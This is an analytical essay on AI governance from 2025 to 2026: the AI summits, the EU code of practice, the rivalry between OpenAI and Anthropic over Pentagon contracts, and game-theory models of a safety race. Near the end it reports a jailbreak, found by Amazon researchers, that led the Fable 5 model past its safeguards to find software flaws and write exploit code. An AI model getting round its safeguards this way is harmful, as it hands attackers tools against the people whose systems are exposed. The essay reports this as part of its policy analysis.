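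Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. Macron defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." The walkout made the two sides look further apart than they were, because they disagreed about how much to regulate but agreed that the race for investment came first. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, according to the German broadcaster DW, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €150 billion from private companies and investors. CSIS observed that Macron had described a European model of AI built on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas the EU used to stress fundamental rights and safety.

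### How the developers judged Paris

Most of the executives were pleased. A few days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said it looked forward to discussing how AI could drive economic growth. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted Europe and the world to adopt AI faster.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, noticed "very different energy" from the earlier summits and seemed to like it. Altman told Axios that people were excited and thought that maybe they could work out how to make the technology safe. Altman also praised Vance's speech, singling out the passage about the scale of the economic opportunity, which Vance had compared to lightning in a bottle. In the remarks that Fox News quoted, Altman did not endorse the speech's attack on European regulation.

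The exception was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a statement Anthropic published, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and proposed three subjects for the next one.

Amodei's first subject was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, including by controlling the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. His second was security. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety frameworks and help measure risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with outside evaluators taking part. His third was the effect on jobs. He thought AI systems would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and that governments should already be monitoring the economic consequences.

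The companies in Paris differed mostly in which of their opinions they chose to voice to an audience of ministers and investors. Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks, as Anthropic had, so the split was not simply between one company that cared about safety and several that didn't. Amodei's first point was also close to what Vance said about China, and would have made it harder to write a text acceptable to Beijing.

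CSIS also noted that many of the Seoul signatories had published their safety frameworks in time for Paris, but none presented its framework there. They used their time on stage to talk about innovation and show new products. The hosts did not put the frameworks on the programme, so the companies had little reason to bring them up.

### The EU code of practice

Five months later, the same companies had to decide on a safety text linked to a law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who sells general-purpose AI models in Europe. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by thirteen independent experts, to help companies fulfil those duties.

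The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and it sets out how they should assess and manage that risk.

A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act, but has to find its own way to prove that it does. Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order a recall were due to start a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

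Most of the large Western developers signed the whole code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu were not among them.

The signatories gave noticeably different reasons:

- Anthropic said the code advanced transparency and accountability, and that the frameworks it requires build on Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic also wanted the rules to stay flexible because the methods for assessing these risks are still developing.
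- OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is mostly about business. EU countries are among OpenAI's largest markets, and it announced its signature together with plans for European data centres, schools and start-up funds. It complained that regulation had too often taken the limelight in Europe.
- Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* is the most reluctant of the three. Google feared that the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe, particularly through departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

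xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

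Meta refused altogether. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. He could point to European chief executives who had asked for more time to comply. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided that signing the same text would reduce their legal uncertainty.

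Comparing these decisions with the companies' record after Seoul gives an untidy picture.

| Developer | Published a safety framework? | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Signed all of it |
| xAI | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral | No | Signed all of it |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Not on the list |

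A developer's willingness to sign one safety text is a poor guide to whether it will sign the next. Meta had voluntarily published a framework, then declined to sign a code that requires one. Mistral signed the code without having published a framework. The code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but not to publish them.

The safety chapter drew fewer objections than one might expect. xAI accepted it while rejecting the rest, Google complained specifically about copyright, delays and secrecy, and Meta objected to the code as a whole. A strict copyright rule could immediately cost a company a great deal because it would affect the data that every developer trains on. A safety framework, by contrast, is mostly a written account of work that the leading companies say they already do.

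The American government criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is exaggerated, since Meta refused and kept its right to sell in Europe, but EU law did help the code attract so many signatures. The companies wanted European customers and had to obey the Act anyway, so the code offered them something in exchange for their promises, which no summit had done. The code also has a regulator to apply it and a standing task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how it should be applied. Of the four degrees of joint position, the code is a common text, and its signatories have obligations to the EU rather than to one another.

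### New Delhi: a larger summit and a milder text

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits because Paris had produced so little. India still held the largest one yet, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, and more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers attended. The exhibition had over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and the organisers kept it open for an extra day because so many people wanted to see it.

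The hosts organized the fourth summit around people, planet and progress. Seven working groups prepared it. Six covered economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, inclusion, skills, science, and efficient use of resources. The other covered "safe and trusted AI", though safety had been in the title of the first summit.

Ninety countries signed the New Delhi declaration, more than had supported any earlier summit text. They included China and the United States, which had not signed in Paris. Bringing the United States back was a diplomatic success for India, but India achieved it by asking very little. The American delegation still rejected global governance of AI. The Paris signatories had promised to reinforce international cooperation on governance, whereas those in New Delhi mostly took note of initiatives that countries could join or ignore.

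In a new set of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others promised to improve how they measure AI's use in the economy and to test how well their models work in different languages and cultural settings. Both goals are sensible. Most tests of AI models are in English, and a model that gives good medical advice in English may give worse advice in Tamil. Testing in more languages also has some safety value, because safeguards that work in one language can fail in another.

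But the companies gave up little by making these commitments. India is a huge market, so a developer whose model works badly in Hindi already has good reason to fix it. Anthropic had already been publishing data on how people use its models at work since the week of the Paris summit. Unlike the more demanding Seoul text, the commitments set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, require no tests for them, and describe no circumstances in which a company would hold back a model.

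India's government and the chip maker Intel ran a campaign that gathered 250,946 pledges about responsible AI from the public in 24 hours. The goal was 5,000, and the total set a Guinness World Record.

The business announcements were far more concrete. Microsoft said its spending on AI for poorer countries was on course to reach $50 billion by 2030. The Indian government planned to add more than 20,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, to the 38,000 already available through a national scheme. The Indian company Sarvam AI presented new language models of its own, and BharatGen, a government-backed project, released one that supports 22 Indian languages. Announcements at the summit totalled around $200 billion, and ministers could present data centres to voters more easily than a statement on governance.

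### The photograph of 19 February

Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were all in New Delhi for the leaders' meeting on 19 February. News agencies reported that Modi gathered 13 technology leaders on the stage and asked them to join hands and raise them for the cameras. Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, each raised a fist instead of taking the other's hand. Altman said afterwards that he had been confused.

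That explanation is plausible, since people on a stage often have only a second or two to work out what a host wants. Altman could also have been both confused and reluctant. The picture attracted attention because the two men's companies were already known rivals and Amodei had worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. It is reasonable but weak evidence of strained relations, and would be much weaker without that history.

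The photograph does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on policy, and on its own it could give the false impression that they agreed on nothing. Both companies sent their chief executives to the event and made the commitments on economic data and languages. Both had also signed the Seoul commitments and the full EU code.

It would have been just as easy to read too much into a picture of them holding hands. That picture would have shown only a joint appearance, which is the weakest kind of joint position, and neither company would have had any obligation to the other.

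### Access against safety

The French and Indian governments had a serious case for changing the agenda. Only a few countries have a frontier developer. A government without one can do little about the thresholds at which OpenAI or Zhipu should stop, but it has to decide now about schools, jobs, electricity and whether its citizens will be able to use AI in their own languages. Most countries would have little part to play in summits that dealt only with catastrophic risk. In Paris, Modi called for democratising the technology and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South.

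The broader agenda also covered harms that the earlier summits had treated lightly. Christy Hoffman, head of the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, warned in Paris that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from Bletchley Park's "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, although they too considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

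Critics replied that AI's risks were getting less attention even as they grew. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report, said that AI posed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. Stanford HAI said safety had become an afterthought at a particularly troubling moment. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious.

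Critics also objected to the format of the New Delhi summit. Company executives had a round table with government leaders, but the programme included nothing at that level for civil society groups, trade unions or human rights defenders. This criticism weakens the hosts' case more than the complaint about safety does, because these groups would normally speak for the people a more inclusive summit is supposed to include.

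A defender of the hosts could answer that safety work continued outside the summits. Governments still had their testing institutes, and Bengio's group published a second report before the New Delhi summit, though without American support. The EU code supported frontier model safety more firmly than any summit had. One could even argue that a summit is a bad place for this work, and that technical bodies and regulators do it better once politicians have lost interest.

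That answer works for Europe but is much weaker for relations between the United States and China, because the leading Chinese developers have not signed the EU code and the summits were one of the few settings where governments and companies from both countries had discussed frontier AI together. The hosts could have kept a small meeting on severe risks inside the large one on development, as the British had done with their session on testing. The thresholds that ministers wanted from Paris would have had to be negotiated in a meeting like that.

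Five days after the photograph at the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, because its competitors would not stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just attended the summit, as had the heads of OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind. The summit had a working group on safe and trusted AI, but the companies' commitments there did not cover when a developer should pause.

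## Why competing developers avoid joint positions

Anthropic cited its competitors when it explained its retreat from pausing, and the best known of them is OpenAI, the company its founders left. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020 and rose to vice president of research. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*, Amodei and a small group of colleagues came to worry about OpenAI's direction and what Amodei saw as too little attention to safety. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. Amodei later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that the models needed strong safeguards.

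When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it reportedly asked Amodei to take over and considered a merger with Anthropic. Amodei reportedly declined both, and Altman soon returned.

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were attacking each other in public. OpenAI had recently decided to put advertising in ChatGPT. In February, less than two weeks before the New Delhi photograph, Anthropic ran four Super Bowl advertisements in which a chatbot, played by an actor, interrupted its advice with a sales pitch. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", said OpenAI would never run advertisements that way, and added that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

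A great deal of money was at stake. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. Constantin (2026), in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*, reported that by June both companies were preparing to list on the stock market.

These events are well documented, but their effect on joint positions can only be inferred. One plausible link is that safety is part of what the companies sell. A developer that tells customers it is more careful than its rival gives up some of that advantage when both sign the same safety text. Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits this theory, because its scaling policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry, and the company would look less distinctive if everyone adopted them.

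### Money on both sides of regulation

People connected with the two companies have also paid for opposing election campaigns through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z that were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The largest network is Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, more precisely traces much of the network's money to an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI. An executive's donation is weaker evidence of company policy than a company's donation. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic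 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs then changed tactics, facing a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost in November, and that Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

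Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, attributed the spending to competing visions of the future within the industry. That explanation is reasonable, though donors can also have narrower motives, such as sparing a company they own the cost of compliance. Whatever the motive, a chief executive can hardly sign a joint call for a state law while the company's investors are paying to defeat the legislator who wrote it.

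### The same red lines, two contracts

The companies' dealings with the US Defense Department show the problem more clearly, because this time they publicly agreed on the substance. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and wanted all four to permit any lawful use of their models. xAI accepted such terms for classified systems on 23 February 2026.

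Anthropic refused three days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from military business, and to use a Korean War-era law to force it to remove the safeguards.

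The next morning Altman said that OpenAI shared these red lines and that "I mostly trust them as a company" (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Later that day OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI relied on technical limits for further protection. It would keep its own safety software in place, have staff with security clearances monitor the models' use, and run the models only in the cloud, where they could not power a weapon in the field. Axios' *Sam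 Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) had reported that such proposals might meet the same resistance as Anthropic's. They did not, so the department evidently objected less to safeguards than to a supplier writing its own prohibitions into a contract.

OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute. It opposed the supply chain label and asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. Altman added that everyone should be willing to accept them, and Fortune (2026) reported that some commentators took this as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. OpenAI also advertised that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's".

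*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) describes an angry internal memo, apparently written within hours of the deal, in which Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's statements "straight up lies". After the memo leaked, Amodei apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March it announced new wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, the gap Amodei had described.

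The timing, the terms OpenAI published and both men's statements are on record. Outsiders can only infer whether OpenAI signed mainly to win the business, to protect the industry from a worse confrontation or to help the military. They can also only infer Anthropic's motives for refusing, which cost it a contract worth up to $200 million but strengthened its reputation for caution.

Anthropic refused alone, and it says the supply chain label that followed has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a San Francisco judge had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

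The companies' leaders never made a joint refusal, although many employees at Anthropic's rivals had wanted a common front. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They argued that the department was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), employees of rival companies later backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over OpenAI's deal.

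### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of problem without reference to particular executives. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five ingredients:

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
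- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Once a team wins, only its precautions affect the risk of disaster. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

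The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

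*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*). More teams or more enmity make it worse, and a larger role for skill makes it better.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

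| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety that far.

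Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Enmity in this model means placing a low value on a rival's success, which doesn't require disliking the rival. If Anthropic's leaders believed that OpenAI would use a powerful model badly, they would place a low value on OpenAI's success even if the two chief executives were close friends. Sincere concern for safety can therefore make a race more dangerous when each team trusts only itself to use such a model well.

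The model does not match the industry well in other ways. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its precautions once. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and can watch what the others do. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust-building, joint projects or mergers could help teams escape the race.

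### When cooperation pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, argues that if every company cuts back on safety to move faster, they end up ranked roughly as before but with more dangerous products. Each would have preferred that they all took more care. Drug companies avoid this problem, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make failures costly for them.

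Companies that cooperate in this sense would maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety and still compete on everything else.

Two imaginary developers, Northlight and Calder, illustrate when this works. Each must choose whether to pace, meaning to deliberately limit how fast it advances, or to race. The invented numbers represent everything a company cares about, including profit and the risk of catastrophe. Northlight's payoff is listed first.

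| | Calder paces | Calder races |
|---|---|---|
| Northlight paces | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Northlight races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Northlight does not know what Calder will do. If *p* is the chance that Calder paces, Northlight's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, if it paces, and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, if it races. Pacing is better only when *p* is above 2/3. Although both companies prefer mutual pacing to every other outcome, Northlight will race if it puts Calder's chance of pacing at 60%.

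Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, which in the example is a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs, which lowers the amount of trust Northlight needs.

| Condition | Change in the example | Chance of pacing Northlight must expect from Calder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2/3 |
| Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more | Both pacing pays 8 instead of 6 | 2/5 |
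| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | Pacing alone pays 2 instead of 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage: exploiting a cooperative rival pays less | Racing alone pays 4 instead of 5 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside: mutual racing is worse | Both racing pays 2 instead of 3 | 1/2 |

If racing alone is instead worth 8, perhaps because the first company to automate its own research would pull far ahead, Northlight expects 3 + 5*p* from racing and still only 1 + 5*p* from pacing. Racing is better by 2 whatever Calder does, so no amount of trust would make pacing the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, but both end up worse off than if they had both paced.

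A penalty can change the result. Suppose the two companies sign an agreement that penalizes either one if it is caught racing, whatever the other did. Pacing becomes the better choice if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 2. The penalty must therefore be above 4 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 20 if they catch a tenth. Better verification allows a smaller penalty, which companies may be more willing to accept.

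Industry bodies provide some evidence that penalties work. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power stations, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. It may have done better because a government regulator monitors its work and can impose sanctions.

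Repeated dealings can also help companies cooperate, because over the years they can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. Analysing only a single round therefore makes cooperation look harder than it is. But very rapid progress would weaken this incentive, because a company that expects to gain a decisive lead this year has little to fear from retaliation next year. Close competition also raises the reward for breaking an agreement.

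In 2018 OpenAI made an unusual promise meant to prevent such a race. If a careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise takes effect only if OpenAI judges that a rival fits this description, and the events of early 2026 suggest that either company would find it hard to say so about the other.

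### The third developer

The example is highly simplified. Real companies can pace development a little or a lot, may disagree about whether a particular training run breaks the agreement, and have different amounts to lose. The payoffs also cover only the two companies, so an outcome that suits both could still be bad for the public.

The most important omission is a third developer outside the agreement. Suppose Meridian, also imaginary, keeps racing while Northlight and Calder pace. It takes some of their customers and adds its own risk of catastrophe, so mutual pacing is now worth 4 to each of them instead of 6. Northlight then does better by racing, even if it is certain that Calder will pace and racing alone is worth only 5. Perfect inspections between the two would not fix this. A large enough penalty could hold them to an agreement, but they would have less reason to sign it. Any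 capable developer could be in Meridian's position, including a Chinese one if the American lead were small enough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a more detailed model of three developers. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain, but each considers only its own losses and keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

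The first of those figures is an assumption. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, and adjusted the strength of competition until the modelled developers chose to race that fast. The comparison is more informative about causes. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

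In the model, a developer that adopts the common rule's pace alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would do little. It does not show that one company's restraint is useless, and the model leaves out the possibility that such restraint makes a later agreement more believable.

### Pacing without an agreement

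Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They ask whether two companies that care only about profit might pace themselves without any government or contract requiring it. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

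A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. If both companies race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction *g* of the maximum speed, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk of disaster. If they start level with each other and with safety, both do better by pacing together when the effective risk of disaster from racing is greater than the growth they give up, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). For example, if racing would raise profits by 4% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing is better once the effective risk exceeds 2% a year.

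Competing companies may not show restraint even when it would benefit them all. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one happens depends on the companies' expectations. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but universal racing is not. A company that is behind always races, while the leader may stop to let its rival or safety catch up.

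*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players each commit to always being safe or always being unsafe. If unsafe development carries less than about a 52% risk of losing everything, only mutual unsafe play is stable. Above about 92%, only mutual safe play is stable. Between those thresholds either pattern can persist, as in the version of the Northlight example where racing alone has a payoff of 5. The thresholds come from the game's payoffs and are not estimates for real AI. The width of the middle range matters more, because two companies facing the same danger could both end up developing safely or both unsafely, depending on what each expected of the other.

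In the 2013 model in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals makes everyone less safe. Newer work by Fudenberg and Koh appears to contradict this. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when a company can hide its latest capabilities until release, because it can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results differ largely because of timing. Teams that choose their precautions once can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while companies that keep adjusting can use it to detect a broken promise and react. Developers considering an agreement are more like the companies that keep adjusting, so the case for outside inspection is stronger than the case for secrecy.

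### Similar views, separate signatures

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches to the Defense Department offer the best test of why developers with similar stated views still sign separately, since they gave this customer the same red lines in the same week. The Seoul commitments and the EU code are useful comparisons because both companies signed them.

Personal hostility explains less than one would think from the headlines, since both companies signed those texts despite it. Amodei's memo came after OpenAI's deal, so it cannot have caused the deal. Bad relations may have made a joint reply less likely during two hectic days in February, though this is a guess.

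Political spending is a plausible explanation for disagreements over particular laws, such as state AI bills, but it does little to explain the military contracts, where the companies said they wanted the same limits. Competition to look safest explains OpenAI's boast about its guardrails better than its decision to sign. That competition also didn't stop either company from signing the EU code, even though signing gave both the same credential.

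Anthropic and OpenAI did not take a joint position partly because their views were less similar than they sounded. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI accepted the law as the contractual limit and trusted its own technical controls to prevent lawful uses it opposed. Two companies can sincerely say "no mass surveillance" and still disagree about who should define it. To agree on a common text, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to settle that question.

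The payoffs explain much of the rest. When Anthropic refused alone, it was in the position of a company that paces while its rival races. A joint refusal would have protected it better, but xAI had already accepted the department's terms and could have taken Meridian's role. Competition law might also have made the companies wary of agreeing to refuse a customer.

The employees' diagnosis, a lack of information, fits less well because by Friday morning both chief executives had told the public where their companies stood. Their positions were similar, but neither had promised to hold out if the other did, so OpenAI was free to make its own deal that evening.

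At Seoul and in Brussels, public authorities offered every developer the same text, and signing it did not hand a contract to a company that refused. The Defense Department bargained with each supplier separately, so one company's refusal created an opening for another. These few cases cannot prove a rule, but this difference explains the pattern better than the chief executives' feelings about each other do. OpenAI did ask the department to offer everyone the same terms it had accepted, but by then Anthropic would have been accepting a contract that its rival had negotiated.

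## The G7 at Evian and three plans for regulation, June and July 2026

Less than four months after their dispute over military contracts, Altman and Amodei met again, this time with the leaders of the G7. France hosted the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June and invited AI executives to a working lunch on the last day. President Macron had invited Altman personally, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said almost nothing in advance about what they would discuss. By the time the lunch began, an American order against Anthropic had given the other governments their own topic to discuss.

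### The order that switched off two models

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called Lutnick's action the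 first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

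Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. When it ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but the other models were on the market, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the company was right, the order took a tool from defenders and did very little to hinder attackers.

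Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the process behind the directive, which it said should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The statement did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model.

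The dispute ended within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

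OpenAI faced a similar but milder intervention. It limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Both interventions went well beyond the executive order President Trump signed in early June, which only invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

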